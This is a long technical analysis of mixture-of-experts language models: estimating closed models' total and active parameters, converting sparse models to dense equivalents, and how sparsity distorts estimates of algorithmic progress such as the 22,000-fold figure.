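Readers asked Erdil how he could infer a model's total parameters when only the active ones are used in the arithmetic. He could because memory, not arithmetic, limits fast text generation, and a batch of tokens needs nearly all the experts. The ceiling of 56 tokens per second for GPT-4 is calculated from all 1.8 trillion parameters. Using only the 275 billion active ones in the formula would give about 110.

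Sparse models still have some advantages over dense models of the same total size. They tend to have fewer layers, so the chips stop to exchange results less often, and they usually exchange less data each time. Epoch AI measured each aspect of GPT-4 by the size of the dense model that would have the same cost:

| Aspect of generating a token | Equivalent dense model |
|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 275 billion |
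| Reading weights from memory | 1.8 trillion |
| Number of layers | 400 billion |
| Data moved between chips | 635 billion |

Arithmetic drops out when generation is fast, because the batches are small. Epoch AI assumed that memory and communication matter equally, and split communication evenly between the number of layers and the data moved. The weighted geometric mean is

1,800^0.5 × 400^0.25 × 635^0.25 ≈ 950 billion

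or about half of GPT-4's total. This is the source of the rule of thumb that an 8-way sparse model, which uses one expert in eight, costs as much to run as a dense model half its size. For a 4-way sparse model the figure is 65 per cent. The rule covers fast generation with short contexts. When a model reads a prompt, arithmetic dominates and the active count is the better guide, while in long contexts the details of the attention design matter more than either count.

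The rule also shows how much error unknown sparsity adds. Suppose a closed model's price and speed match those of a dense model with 100 billion parameters. It could be a dense model of that size or an 8-way sparse model with 200 billion parameters, so the total is uncertain by a factor of two. The active count is uncertain by a factor of more than three, since a 200-billion-parameter model with GPT-4's sparsity ratio would have only about 31 billion active parameters. Estimates of training compute based on the active count have this wider error. Epoch AI concludes that speed is probably a better guide to a model's total parameters than to its active ones.

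Extending the rule to 2026 models is risky. Epoch AI's general formula divides the total parameter count by the ratio (number of experts)^0.44 / (number of active experts)^0.63, which gives Kimi K3 a dense equivalent of about 800 billion parameters. But the derivation treats each expert as a full-sized feed-forward block, as in GPT-4, whereas K3 has 896 far narrower experts.

### Testing the forecast

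Tests of memorized knowledge can check estimates of a model's size without relying on information about servers or prices. In *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, Li (2026) asked models 1,400 factual questions of increasing obscurity and calibrated the scores on 93 open-weight models of known size. A tenfold increase in parameters adds about 16 percentage points to the score. Among sparse models, total parameters explain 67 per cent of the variation in scores and active parameters 41 per cent, so the test mainly measures total parameters. The 90 per cent range for its size estimates extends about a factor of three in either direction.

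GPT-4 scored 68.6 per cent and GPT-4o 65.4. On Li's calibration line, these scores correspond to roughly 620 billion and 390 billion parameters. This decline would be much smaller than the ninefold one Erdil inferred, although his figures for both models lie within the error ranges.

The test's estimates for several 2025 models are close to or above GPT-4's reported 1.8 trillion parameters: about 2 trillion for GPT-5 and xAI's Grok-4, and 3 trillion for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The range around each estimate includes 1.8 trillion, so the estimates don't show whether Erdil's 80 per cent forecast came true. All three models score clearly higher than GPT-4 did on the same test, which is more favourable to the forecast. Claude Opus 4.1 also scores higher than GPT-4, but only when it reasons before answering. The 2025 models with disclosed sizes in the table above are evidence against the forecast,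 since even Kimi K2 was little more than half GPT-4's size.

By mid-2026 the evidence for regrowth in total parameters was much stronger. Li's central estimates are 3.5 trillion for Claude Fable 5 and 4.7 trillion for GPT-5.5. The Straits Times' *Chinese start-up Moonshot unveils ‘world’s largest’ open AI model Kimi K3* (2026) reports that the largest Chinese models before K3, LongCat-2.0 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, had 1.6 trillion. Three days after K3's launch, Alibaba previewed a 2.4-trillion-parameter model. Erdil was right that the decline would end, although open-weight models did not return to GPT-4's size until 2026. The 60 per cent forecast covers three years from the release of the next generation, so it remains open until 2028. Growth so far is well within its tenfold limit.

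Knowledge tests can also make models appear to shrink. Li's estimate for Anthropic's Opus line falls from about 1.3 trillion parameters for version 4.6 to 236 billion for version 4.8. Li attributes the drop to the later model declining to answer more often, which the test counts as ignorance.

*Inferring the Size of Large Language Models From Popular Text Memorization* (Nikolić, 2026) measured how accurately models continue famous texts such as *Alice in Wonderland*. A curve based on dense models of known size gave estimates of 139 billion parameters for GPT-4o and 866 billion for Claude Opus 4.6. Such a curve can't give precise sizes for sparse models, and any closed model may be sparse, so Nikolić claims only that GPT-4o has at least 111 billion parameters and Claude Opus 4.6 at least 433 billion. These minimums are compatible with the other estimates but too low to test the forecast. No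 fixed multiplier can turn them into estimates, because the minimum ranged from 11 to 86 per cent of the true total for 16 sparse models of known size.

### Server memory and compute budgets

Some outside analysts attribute the dip and recovery to the memory of the servers that run the models. A server with eight H100 chips has 640 gigabytes. If half holds weights and half holds the context of users' conversations, the server can fit a model with 160 billion parameters at 16 bits each, 320 billion at 8 bits or 640 billion at 4 bits. Erdil's estimates for GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet fall within this range. Nvidia's later GB200 rack links 72 chip packages and has about 14 terabytes, enough for 14 trillion parameters at 4 bits on the same assumption.

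Active parameters depend on the compute budget instead. If a developer trains on r tokens per active parameter, the rule C ≈ 6 × N × D becomes C ≈ 6 × r × N², so

active parameters ≈ √(C ÷ 6r)

If 120 tokens per active parameter is the best ratio for an 8-way sparse model, a training run of 2 × 10^26 FLOP would call for about 530 billion active parameters and 4.2 trillion in total, several times what an eight-chip server can hold. On this account, developers in 2024 had the compute to train larger models but couldn't run them efficiently. Total parameters should then jump when servers with more memory arrive, while active parameters grow with the square root of training compute.

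*Inference economics of language models* casts doubt on the role of memory, finding that efficient setups on Nvidia hardware seldom run short of it because speed requires spreading a model over many chips. The 173 chips that would run GPT-4 fastest have almost 14 terabytes between them, nearly four times what its weights need at 16 bits. Defenders of the memory argument can reply that the limit is the memory within one group of closely linked chips, since communication between groups is slower. Consistent with this, Moonshot AI recommends running K3 on systems of 64 or more chips because the model benefits from a larger group with fast connections. Even so, the limit makes large models more expensive to run but does not rule them out. OpenAI ran GPT-4 on the hardware of 2023, although 1.8 trillion parameters would not have fitted in one eight-chip server even at 4 bits.

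The compute budget alone does not determine the active count either. *Kimi K2* reports training on 15.5 trillion tokens, or 484 per active parameter, four times the ratio assumed above. Greater sparsity probably raises the best ratio, but a developer that expects heavy use also has reason to keep the active count low and train on more tokens. The evidence is mixed on whether the total and active counts move independently. Both rose from K2 to K3, the total 2.8-fold and the active count 3.3-fold. But the active count fell from 22 billion to 17 billion between the 235-billion-parameter version of Alibaba's Qwen3 and the 397-billion version of Qwen3.5, both of which Nikolić tested.

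## How large a dense model is a sparse model worth?

Epoch AI's rule of thumb is that an 8-way sparse model costs as much to run as a dense model half its size. Converting by performance is harder, because someone has to train both kinds of model and find a pair that perform equally well. Researchers have published such comparisons since 2022, and their estimates of how much training compute sparse models save range from less than twofold to sevenfold or more.

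### The effective parameter count

The first systematic conversion came from DeepMind. Clark, de las Casas and colleagues (2022), in *Unified Scaling Laws for Routed Language Models*, trained 168 models with up to 512 experts per routed layer and up to 200 billion total parameters. They tried three ways of assigning tokens to experts. Every model saw 130 billion tokens, whatever its size. One formula fitted the losses of all three methods:

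log L = a log N + b log E + c log N log E + d

Here L is the loss, N the number of active parameters and E the number of experts. The coefficients a and b are negative, so larger models and more experts both lower the loss. But c is positive, so extra experts help less as N grows. The full version replaces E with an adjusted value, Ê, because the benefit of adding experts levels off when there are very many.

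The effective parameter count, N̄, is the size of the dense model for which the formula predicts the same loss:

N̄ = N^(α(Ê) ÷ α(E₀)) × (Ê ÷ E₀)^(b ÷ α(E₀)), with α(x) = a + c log x

where E₀ is the adjusted value for a dense model. Rearranging makes the behaviour easier to see:

N̄ = N × (Ê ÷ E₀)^s, with s = (b + c log N) ÷ α(E₀)

For the best of the three methods, a is −0.082, b is −0.108 and c is 0.009. This makes the exponent s about 0.45 for a model with 100 million active parameters and 0.23 for one with 10 billion. With 64 experts, the smaller model would be worth a dense model about 4.6 times its active size, and the larger one about 2.1 times. The exponent reaches zero at 937 billion active parameters, where routing would stop helping. For the other two methods, it reaches zero at 85 and 83 billion.

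Later work disagreed, mainly because every model had been trained on the same 130 billion tokens. That is 100 tokens per parameter for a dense model with 1.3 billion parameters but only 0.14 for one with 937 billion. The Chinchilla study recommended about 20. A shortage of data hurts a sparse model more because each expert sees only a fraction of the tokens. In *Towards Greater Leverage*, the Ling team at the Chinese company Ant Group argues that the fixed dataset left the sparse models undertrained relative to the dense ones. Abnar and colleagues report that other researchers also blamed the constant size of the experts.

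Clark and colleagues had anticipated part of this. They stated that their numbers held only for 130 billion tokens and expected the cutoff to rise with more data. When they trained their smallest model on four times as much data, the loss fell by 0.05 without routing and by 0.07 with 512 experts.

### The geometric-mean rule

An informal rule needs no fitted coefficients:

dense-equivalent size ≈ √(total parameters × active parameters)

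The rule gives a dense equivalent of 32 billion parameters for the invented model with 100 billion total and 10 billion active parameters, and about 540 billion for Kimi K3. It circulates in online forums, and its origin is unclear. On Hacker News, suprjami called it the current rule of thumb and used it to estimate that a model with 200 billion total and 3 billion active parameters is worth a dense model of about 24 billion. Another user replied that the rule was years old and probably no longer relevant.

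The rule comes without a derivation. It implies that, for a given number of active parameters, the dense equivalent grows with the square root of the sparsity ratio at every scale. In Clark and colleagues' formula, the corresponding exponent is one half only at around 40 million active parameters, and it falls as that number grows.

*Confidence-Adaptive SwiGLU for Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) uses a variant that applies the square root only to the experts. It adds the always-active parameters to the expert parameters multiplied by √(k ÷ E), where each token uses k of the E experts. For the invented model, this gives 4 + 96 × √(8 ÷ 128) = 28 billion. The paper uses this effective size to decide how many tokens to train on, and justifies the formula only by the intuition that capacity grows more slowly than the number of experts.

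Theory doesn't supply the missing derivation either. *Generalization and Scaling Laws for Mixture-of-Experts Transformers* (Zoubeirou a Mayaki, 2026) proves a three-term upper bound on a sparse model's error. The first term falls as the active parameter count grows, the second rises with the active parameter count divided by the number of training examples, and the third covers the number of possible routing patterns. The total parameter count has no term of its own, and the third term depends on the number of experts only logarithmically. But this is a worst-case guarantee for a simplified class of models, so real models can do better if their experts specialize.

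Three comparisons give an idea of the rule's accuracy:

| Model | Total | Active | Rule's estimate | Comparable dense model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeekMoE | 16 billion | 2.8 billion | 6.7 billion | 7 billion |
| Qwen3.5 122B | 122 billion | 10 billion | 35 billion | 27 billion |
| Ling-mini-beta | 17.5 billion | 0.85 billion | 3.9 billion | 6.1 billion |

The Qwen comparison is suprjami's informal judgement. The other two come from *Towards Greater Leverage*, and the last is from an experiment designed to make the comparison. The rule's estimate is within a factor of 1.6 in all three comparisons, but it is too high for one model and too low for another.

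### Efficiency leverage

The Ling team calls the compute-equivalent gain of a sparse model over a dense one "efficiency leverage". If both models train on the same number of tokens, the leverage is roughly the dense model's parameter count divided by the sparse model's active parameter count. Multiplying the active count by the leverage therefore gives an estimate of the equivalent dense model's size.

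The team trained more than 300 models with up to 28 billion parameters. It first looked for the best learning rate and batch size for each kind of model at each compute budget. Sparse models preferred larger batches and slightly lower learning rates, so using the same settings for both kinds would have put one at a disadvantage. The team then looked for the best way to divide compute between model size and data. At any budget, the best sparse model did less computation per token than the best dense one and trained on more tokens.

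With those settings fixed, the researchers changed one feature of the architecture at a time, using between about 10^18 and 3 × 10^20 FLOP per run:

- The activation ratio is the share of experts that process a token. The researchers kept the computation per token constant and enlarged the pool of experts until the ratio fell from 100 to 0.8 per cent. Loss fell all the way, at every budget.
- Granularity measures how finely the experts are divided. Many small experts beat a few large ones up to a granularity of about 12, after which loss rose again.
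- Other choices, such as the number of shared experts and the placement of dense layers, mattered much less.

A single formula combines the main effects:

leverage = Â^(a + d log C + γ(log G)² + β log G)

C is training compute, G is granularity, and Â is approximately the activation ratio plus 0.016. The fitted values are a = 1.23, d = −0.0761, γ = 0.0167 and β = −0.117. The figures below assume a granularity of 12 and use base-10 logarithms for compute and base-2 logarithms for granularity. These bases reproduce the team's published optimum and its forecast of just over 7.

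| Activation ratio | 10^20 FLOP | 10^22 FLOP | 10^24 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 1.9 | 2.4 | 2.9 |
| 12.5% | 2.6 | 3.6 | 4.8 |
| 3.1% | 4.6 | 7.2 | 11.5 |

Efficiency leverage therefore changes with scale, but in the opposite direction from what Clark and colleagues predicted. The last column extrapolates more than 3,000 times beyond the largest runs used to derive the formula.

The team tested the middle column by training Ling-mini-beta, which has 17.5 billion total and 0.85 billion active parameters, and a dense model with 6.1 billion parameters on the same trillion tokens. Their final losses differed by about 0.01. Across a wide range of benchmarks, the sparse model averaged 45.5 and the dense model 44.0. Since the dense model used 7.2 times as many parameters per token, the sparse model matched it with less than a seventh of the compute.

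A trillion tokens is about three times the compute-optimal amount for the dense model and about four times for the sparse one, according to the team's own allocation formulas. Both models were overtrained to a similar degree, so the comparison doesn't obviously favour the sparse one. But it covers only one pair of models, trained by the team that proposed the formula.

### Comparisons at equal total size

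The Ling experiments set no limit on the size of the expert pool. A developer with a fixed amount of memory has to limit it, so other researchers have also compared models with the same total number of parameters.

Abnar and colleagues varied sparsity with the total parameter count either free to grow or fixed, using compute budgets from 3 × 10^19 to 10^21 FLOP. When the total could grow, more sparsity always lowered the loss. When it was fixed, loss was lowest at a particular level of sparsity, beyond which the model had too few active parameters. That level rose with both model size and compute, and approached 100 per cent inactive experts for the largest models.

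Li, Xuyang and colleagues (2025), in *Mixture-of-Experts Can Surpass Dense LLMs Under Strictly Equal Resource*, found instead that the best share of active parameters was about 20 per cent at both model sizes they tested. They trained nearly 200 models with about 2 billion total parameters and more than 50 with about 7 billion, and varied the active share from 8.7 to 58 per cent.

Li and colleagues suspect that Abnar and colleagues' largest models were undertrained, and the arithmetic supports them. At 10^20 FLOP, a dense model with 30 billion parameters can process only about 560 million tokens, or one token for every 54 parameters. A model of that size can process more data on the same budget only if fewer of its parameters are active, so extreme sparsity is bound to look good. Li and colleagues gave every model at least 20 tokens per total parameter. But their result covers only a narrow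 range of sizes, so it can't show that activating 20 per cent of parameters remains best for models a hundred times larger.

At 2 billion total parameters, the best sparse model had a loss 0.0064 bits per character lower than that of a tuned dense model that used the same compute. A second dense model, with 1.8 times the compute, had a loss 0.0049 lower than the sparse model's. Interpolating between the two dense models, a dense model would need about 1.4 times the sparse model's compute to match it, which is a compute-equivalent gain of about 1.4.

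This result also shows that a sparse model's dense equivalent can exceed its total parameter count. The sparse model had about 400 million active parameters and 2 billion in total, yet it predicted text better than a 2-billion-parameter dense model. It could do so because it processed 4.6 times as many tokens for the same compute. *Joint MoE Scaling Laws* (2025), a study of more than 280 training runs, similarly finds that a sparse model can beat a dense one of equal total size if its training data grow in proportion to the number of experts.

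### Why the measured gains differ

| Source | What the two models share | Sparse model | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | total parameters | 20% of parameters active | 1.4 times less compute |
| Clark and colleagues | training tokens | 32 experts, 110 million active parameters | 3.4 times less compute |
| *Towards Greater Leverage* | training tokens | 3.4% of experts active | 7.2 times less compute |

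Much of the spread in estimates comes from what researchers hold fixed. If they fix total parameters, a sparse model has fewer active parameters than a dense one and can compensate only by training on more data. If they fix active parameters, the sparse model gets extra experts without a penalty, because the comparison ignores the memory they use. The estimates also cover models of different sparsity. By the Ling formula, activating 3.1 per cent of the experts instead of a quarter triples the gain at 10^22 FLOP. Accounts of algorithmic progress that credit mixtures of experts with a factor of 2 therefore use a figure from the low end of the range.

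The dense baseline matters just as much. Li and colleagues tuned the shape of their dense models, and the Ling team tuned learning rates for both dense and sparse models. Comparisons between released models control for much less. *MobileMoE* (2026) reports that its small sparse models match dense ones while using 2 to 4 times fewer active parameters. But the dense models include Alibaba's Qwen3.5, which had its own training data and methods, so the measured gain also includes the effects of these and any other differences between the developers.

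Small errors in loss also turn into large errors in size. *The qs Inequality* (2026) converts a difference in loss into a dense equivalent using Kaplan and colleagues' scaling law:

dense equivalent = baseline size × (baseline loss ÷ sparse loss)^(1 ÷ 0.076)

The equivalent dense model's size is inversely proportional to the loss raised to a power of about 13. A sparse model whose loss is 5 per cent lower than a dense baseline's is therefore worth a dense model nearly twice the baseline's size, and a 1 per cent error in the loss changes the estimated size by 14 per cent. A poorly tuned baseline can thus account for much of a reported gain.

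Because the supply of text is limited, a sparse model that needs 4.6 times as many tokens may have to be trained on the same text repeatedly. Li and colleagues trained both kinds of model on the same unique text, repeating it for the sparse ones. The sparse models still had lower loss, but by a smaller margin. Two passes over the text did little harm, but more than two made results worse for the 7-billion-parameter models.

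These gains are all measured in FLOP, but sparse models often get fewer useful operations out of a chip. The router sends uneven loads to the experts, and the experts' smaller matrices use the hardware less efficiently. Li and colleagues trained the second dense model, with nearly twice the compute, to allow for this. If a sparse run reaches only half the utilization of a dense one, a sevenfold saving in operations becomes a 3.5-fold saving in chip time, and a 1.4-fold gain becomes a loss. Chip time affects a developer's budget but not whether a model crosses a legal threshold stated in FLOP.

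Two sparse models with the same published total and active parameter counts can have different dense equivalents. *Towards Principled Design of Mixture-of-Experts Language Models under Memory and Inference Constraints* (2026) finds that the number of experts affects performance separately from these counts, which fits the Ling team's results on granularity.

### Equal loss and equal ability

Most of these conversions match models by loss, which averages over all kinds of text. Clark and colleagues noticed early that the equivalent dense size depends on the test. Their network with 110 million active parameters and 32 experts was equivalent to a dense model with 370 million parameters on their own validation text, 284 million on LAMBADA, where a model must supply the last word of a passage, and 535 million on The Pile, a large mixed collection of text.

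The pattern is clearest for memorized knowledge. *Mixture of Parrots* (2024) trained models on invented phone books and found the largest book from which each could recall more than 90 per cent of the numbers. Sparse models matched dense ones with the same total number of parameters, even when each token used only 2 of 64 experts. One sparse model with 42 million active parameters beat a dense model with ten times as many parameters.

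The pattern also holds outside the laboratory. Another Li, who uses factual questions to infer the size of closed models, found that sparse models score 2 to 4 percentage points higher than dense ones with the same total parameters. For recalling facts, then, a sparse model is worth roughly a dense model with the same total parameter count.

Reasoning benefits less from added experts. Abnar and colleagues summarize the rest of *Mixture of Parrots* as finding that adding experts soon stops helping with reasoning, so sparse models fall behind dense ones of equal total size. This is unsurprising, because the dense models do far more computation per token. Abnar and colleagues' own experiments provide stronger evidence, because sparser models did worse on reading tests such as SQuAD and CoQA even at equal loss. If the cause is too little computation per token, letting a model write out its reasoning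 should help, since each extra token adds computation. When they tried this, sparse models gained more than dense models with a similar number of active parameters.

Other experiments don't reproduce the weakness in reading. *MobileMoE* reports that sparse models have their largest advantage on knowledge and reading, and Ling-mini-beta beat the dense model it was compared with on both levels of RACE, a set of school reading exams. These models were trained on far more data than Abnar and colleagues' models, so the weakness may be specific to small experiments.

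The evidence on harder reasoning is mixed even within one pair of models:

| Test | Dense 6.1B | Ling-mini-beta |
|---|---|---|
| BBH (varied reasoning puzzles) | 48.0 | 35.7 |
| Multi-LogiEval (logical deduction) | 55.6 | 61.3 |
| GSM8K (school word problems) | 59.2 | 58.0 |
| MATH (competition problems) | 23.7 | 29.8 |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 51.1 | 53.1 |

The sparse model trails the dense model by 12 points on BBH, the dense model's largest lead on any benchmark the Ling team reports. An average score does not show this gap. A general weakness in reasoning is an unlikely explanation, because it should also lower scores on logic and competition mathematics, where the sparse model is ahead.

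Li and colleagues' results with 7-billion-parameter models suggest that the degree of sparsity matters. With 20 per cent of its parameters active, their sparse model scored 60.0 on BBH, against 58.0 for a dense model trained with nearly twice the compute. Sparser versions fell behind that dense model in every category. After further training on example answers, they overtook it on knowledge, but a clear gap remained in mathematics. Ling-mini-beta, with about 5 per cent of its parameters active, is well inside the range where Li and colleagues would expect a sparse model to fall behind a dense one.

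In Li and colleagues' experiments, repeating training text raised the sparse models' loss only slightly, but at 7 billion parameters it cut the MMLU score from 32.9 to 24.6, about what guessing among four options would give. They conclude that repetition damages knowledge and barely affects reasoning, although individual reasoning scores moved a lot in both directions. A developer short of fresh text could therefore lose the sparse model's main advantage without seeing much change in the loss.

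### One model, eight answers

Ling-mini-beta is a good model to convert to a dense equivalent because its architecture, its training data volume and the dense model it was compared with are public. Its router sends each token to 12 of 384 experts. The total and active parameter counts imply that about 17.2 billion parameters belong to the routed experts and 0.3 billion are always active.

| Convention | Dense equivalent |
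|---|---|
| Active parameters | 0.85 billion |
| Clark and colleagues' effective parameter count | 2.2 to 2.7 billion |
| Square root applied to the experts only | 3.3 billion |
| Geometric mean of total and active | 3.9 billion |
| Efficiency-leverage formula at 10^22 FLOP | 5.9 billion |
| Dense model with nearly equal loss | 6.1 billion |
| Epoch AI's formula for the cost of running it | 6.1 billion |
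| Total parameters | 17.5 billion |

Clark and colleagues' figure is a range because their models routed tokens in only half the layers. The lower value comes from treating 12 of 384 experts as 1 of 32, and the higher one from matching the ratio of total to active parameters. Both were calculated assuming 130 billion training tokens, which is probably why they are too low for a model trained on a trillion.

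The agreement between Epoch AI's formula and the measured value is a coincidence, since the formula estimates serving cost, not quality.

The measured dense equivalent of 6.1 billion parameters is the best answer for general performance, but almost no commercial model has a dense counterpart trained on the same data, so estimating a commercial model's effective compute usually means choosing a formula. For Ling-mini-beta's trillion training tokens, the formulas based on loss or rules of thumb give between 1.3 × 10^22 and 3.5 × 10^22 FLOP, although the training run used only about 5 × 10^21.

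## The 22,000-fold estimate of algorithmic progress and the share of sparse models

In *Algorithmic progress in language models*, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) estimate that better training methods improved language models between 2014 and 2023 about as much as 22,000 times more compute would have. Later studies have tried to explain, correct or update this estimate. Mixtures of experts are one of the methods that spread during those years, and estimates of their contribution are mostly between twofold and sevenfold. Counting a sparse model's total parameters instead of its active ones can change the result by more than that.

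### From 231 models to one rate

Ho and colleagues collected more than 400 language models, most from about 200 published papers. They measured performance by perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the loss, on standard text datasets (two sets of Wikipedia articles and the Penn Treebank). For 231 models they also had the publication date, parameter count and training dataset size. The main analysis used at most three models from any one paper.

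They started from the Chinchilla scaling law, in which loss falls as the number of parameters N and the amount of training data D grow:

L = E + A ÷ N^α + B ÷ D^β

E is the loss that no model can avoid, and the other letters are constants. To bring in progress over time, they assumed that better methods act like extra parameters and extra data. A model published in year Y then performs as if it had

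N_eff = N × e^(g(Y − Y₀)) and D_eff = D × e^(h(Y − Y₀))

where Y₀ is a reference year and g and h are yearly growth rates. Compute is proportional to N × D, so effective compute grows at the rate g + h and doubles every ln 2 ÷ (g + h) years. The compute needed for a given performance halves in the same time.

In the paper's best fit, h is about 1.27 and g is almost exactly zero, which gives a halving time of 6.6 months. When Ho and colleagues repeated the fit on resampled data, the median was 6.1 months. They also tried other forms of the equation, and the pooled results had a median of 7.5 months, with a 90 per cent range of 1.7 to 22.5 months. The paper's first version, from March 2024, had a median of 8.4 months, before Ho and colleagues corrected errors in the data. Most people quote the rounded figure of "about eight months".

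The 22,000-fold estimate comes from applying the pooled rate, one doubling every 7.5 months, over nine years. That is 14.4 doublings, and 2^14.4 is about 22,000. Later papers often give the period as 2012 to 2023, the span of the dataset, but Ho and colleagues extrapolated from 2014, the date of their earliest model with known training compute. Over eleven years, the same rate would give about 200,000.

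Even for nine years, the total is very uncertain. A halving time of 22.5 months, at the slow end of the range, would make it only 28-fold. Ho and colleagues did not observe a gain as large as 10,000-fold between actual models in their data, and they warned that some innovations may bring little benefit at small scales. Epoch AI, where most of the team worked, also cautions against applying the result to models trained on small compute budgets.

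### How sparse models enter the data

Ho and colleagues recorded the parameter count reported in each model's paper. They left out models that use retrieval, pruning, automated architecture search, distillation or caches, because they expected such models to scale differently. They did not exclude mixtures of experts, although the same reason applies to them. A sparse model could therefore enter the sample, probably with its total parameter count, since developers usually advertise that figure. The paper gives no separate rule for active parameters and doesn't identify any sparse models in the sample. It mentions mixtures of experts as a limitation, because the Chinchilla law describes dense transformers and GPT-4 was rumoured to be sparse. Ho and colleagues expected their main results to hold anyway.

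If some sparse models were entered at their total parameter count, the effect on the fitted rate was probably small. Suppose five of the 231 models were sparse, each was overcounted tenfold, and they appeared three years later than the average model, in a sample whose dates have a standard deviation of two years. In a simple straight-line fit of efficiency against time, the overcount would lower the trend by 0.016 orders of magnitude a year. Over nine years that is a factor of 1.4, which would turn a true 22,000 into about 16,000. The actual fit is more complicated because it uses parameters and data separately, and an overcount affects only the parameter term.

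Ho and colleagues tested an equation based on compute alone. It gave implausible halving times of one to five months, and its errors on models left out of the fit were about 15 times as large as those of their preferred equation. They rejected it because it treats parameters and data as interchangeable, which implies that a model with a single parameter could match a larger one if trained on enough text.

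### What a wrong count does to a comparison

Many estimates of progress compare just two models, and there the full error remains. Let s be the sparse model's sparsity ratio. Using total parameters multiplies its training compute by s, so

measured gain = dense compute ÷ (s × sparse compute) = true gain ÷ s

For the hypothetical model, which has a sparsity ratio of 10, the true gain of 3 comes out as 0.3. A method that cuts compute by two thirds therefore appears to need more than three times as much compute as the one it replaced.

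Published models can produce the same reversal. Du and colleagues found that GLaM matched GPT-3 with roughly half the training compute, a 1.9-fold efficiency gain that may come partly from GLaM's training data. If the formula included all 1.2 trillion of GLaM's parameters, GLaM would appear to have used 2 × 10^24 FLOP, and GPT-3 would look more than six times as efficient.

In a longer series, the size of the error depends on the first and last models. The next table is based on the assumptions that methods really improved 22,000-fold over nine years, that the series starts with a dense model and ends with a sparse one, and that the analyst uses total parameters for the sparse model.

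| Sparsity ratio of the last model | Measured gain | Apparent halving time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (dense) | 22,000 | 7.5 months |
| 10 (invented model) | 2,200 | 9.7 months |
| 27 (as in Kimi K3) | 815 | 11 months |
| 1,000 (as in Switch-C) | 22 | 24 months |

Using total parameters distorts the growth rate only when the sparsity ratio changes across the series, because the error from a constant ratio cancels out. Over the 40 months from GPT-4 to Kimi K3, the ratio rose from about 6.5 (according to the leaked figures) to 27, a factor of about 1.5 a year. At that rate, using total parameters would make a true threefold yearly improvement look twofold.

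A different error arises when a forecaster combines total parameters with a gain measured elsewhere. Suppose a developer moves from a dense model trained with 6 × 10^22 FLOP to the invented sparse model, trained with 6 × 10^23:

| Method of accounting | Growth in compute | Algorithmic gain | Growth in effective compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active parameters | 10 | 3 | 30 |
| Total parameters, gain inferred from performance | 100 | 0.3 | 30 |
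| Total parameters, gain of 3 taken from experiments | 100 | 3 | 300 |

In the middle row, the two mistakes offset each other, so the growth in effective compute is right, but the analyst attributes gains from better algorithms to additional compute. In the last row, the result is too high by the full sparsity ratio because the analyst counts the idle experts twice. Using the total parameter count inflates compute tenfold, and the experimental gain then includes the benefit of those experts again.

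### Rebuilding the total from its parts

Gundlach and colleagues measured the gains from individual innovations and checked whether they added up, whereas Ho and colleagues had inferred progress from published results. Starting with a transformer of only 3.6 million parameters, they changed one component at a time and compared the compute needed to reach the same loss.

| Change | Compute-equivalent gain |
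|---|---|
| Normalizing the data before each block instead of after it | 1.87 |
| AdamW instead of plain gradient descent as the training algorithm | 1.67 |
| Rotary instead of sinusoidal encoding of word positions | 1.44 |
| SwiGLU instead of GeLU in the feed-forward blocks | 1.17 |
| Newer schedules for the learning rate | less than 1.05 |

Multiplying gains of this kind exaggerates their joint effect. Based on the individual results, a modern transformer should have been 21.7 times as efficient as an LSTM, the type of network transformers replaced, but the measured figure was 7.9. For the changes made to the transformer after 2017, the predicted gain was 3.55-fold and the measured gain was 1.33-fold. Gundlach and colleagues compare this to testing a modern engine's contribution by putting a Model T engine in a modern car. The car might run worse than the original Model T because the parts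 don't fit together, so the test would overstate what the modern engine contributes.

The total came to 76-fold after including generous estimates from the literature for the gains from sparse models, better data and better tokenizers (which split text into tokens). Ho and colleagues' figure is about 290 times larger.

Gundlach and colleagues found most of the missing gain by varying the scale. They trained transformers with 1.6 to 29 million parameters and LSTMs with 1.6 to 20.5 million. After subtracting an unavoidable loss of 1.9, they found that the transformer's loss fell with compute as C^−0.093 and the LSTM's as C^−0.067. The transformer's advantage therefore grows with scale, from 7.9-fold at a high loss to 29-fold at the lowest loss they compared. Sanderson and colleagues had suggested such an effect in *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025), where they estimated a 20- to 50-fold advantage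 for the transformer at around 10^19 FLOP.

Extending the curves to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, which Gundlach and colleagues take as typical of notable models in 2023, gives this reconstruction:

| Step | Gain |
|---|---|
| From LSTMs to transformers, with compute divided as Kaplan and colleagues advised | 352 |
| From Kaplan's division of compute between size and data to Chinchilla's | 3.7 |
| Everything else, including mixtures of experts | 2.6 |
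| Total | about 3,360 |

On a logarithmic scale, the first two steps make up 88 per cent of the total. The remaining gap to 22,000 is a factor of 6.5.

The reconstruction extrapolates the curves tens of thousands of times beyond the largest transformer in the experiments, which used roughly 2 × 10^17 FLOP. Raising or lowering the difference between the two exponents by 25 per cent, while keeping the measured loss at 10^16 FLOP fixed, gives totals from 485 to 35,860. The Chinchilla step is also uncertain. Ho and colleagues estimated in the final version of their paper that it reduced the compute needed by at most 1.6-fold, even at PaLM's scale. Using 1.6 instead of 3.7 would cut the total to about 1,450.

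### Twofold or sevenfold

Gundlach and colleagues took a factor of 2 for mixtures of experts from the literature. They did not test these models, which are hard to train and measure at such small scales. Nearly all of that factor seems to be included in the total, because multiplying it by the measured 1.33 for the other changes gives 2.66, close to the 2.6 in the table. If so, sparse models account for about 8.5 per cent of the total on a logarithmic scale. At Ho and colleagues' rate of progress, a factor of 2 takes seven and a half months.

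An appendix to the revised version of Gundlach and colleagues' paper lists five sources for the factor:

- Riquelme and colleagues (2021) reported slightly less than 2, for models that classify images.
- Comparisons at equal compute by He (2024) suggested substantially less than 2.
- Li and colleagues (2025), whose comparison at equal total size appears in the previous section, found that a sparse model approached the performance of a dense one with about twice the compute.
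- Muennighoff and colleagues (2024) reported larger gains, but without a controlled comparison at equal compute.
- Tay and colleagues (2023) found that sparse and dense models scaled similarly, with noisy results.

The appendix treats 2 as an upper limit, while the reconstruction uses it as the estimate. But the evidence is poorly suited to setting an upper limit. One source concerns images, and Li and colleagues held total parameters fixed, which gives a lower figure than letting the number of experts grow. The Ling team let it grow and measured a sevenfold saving.

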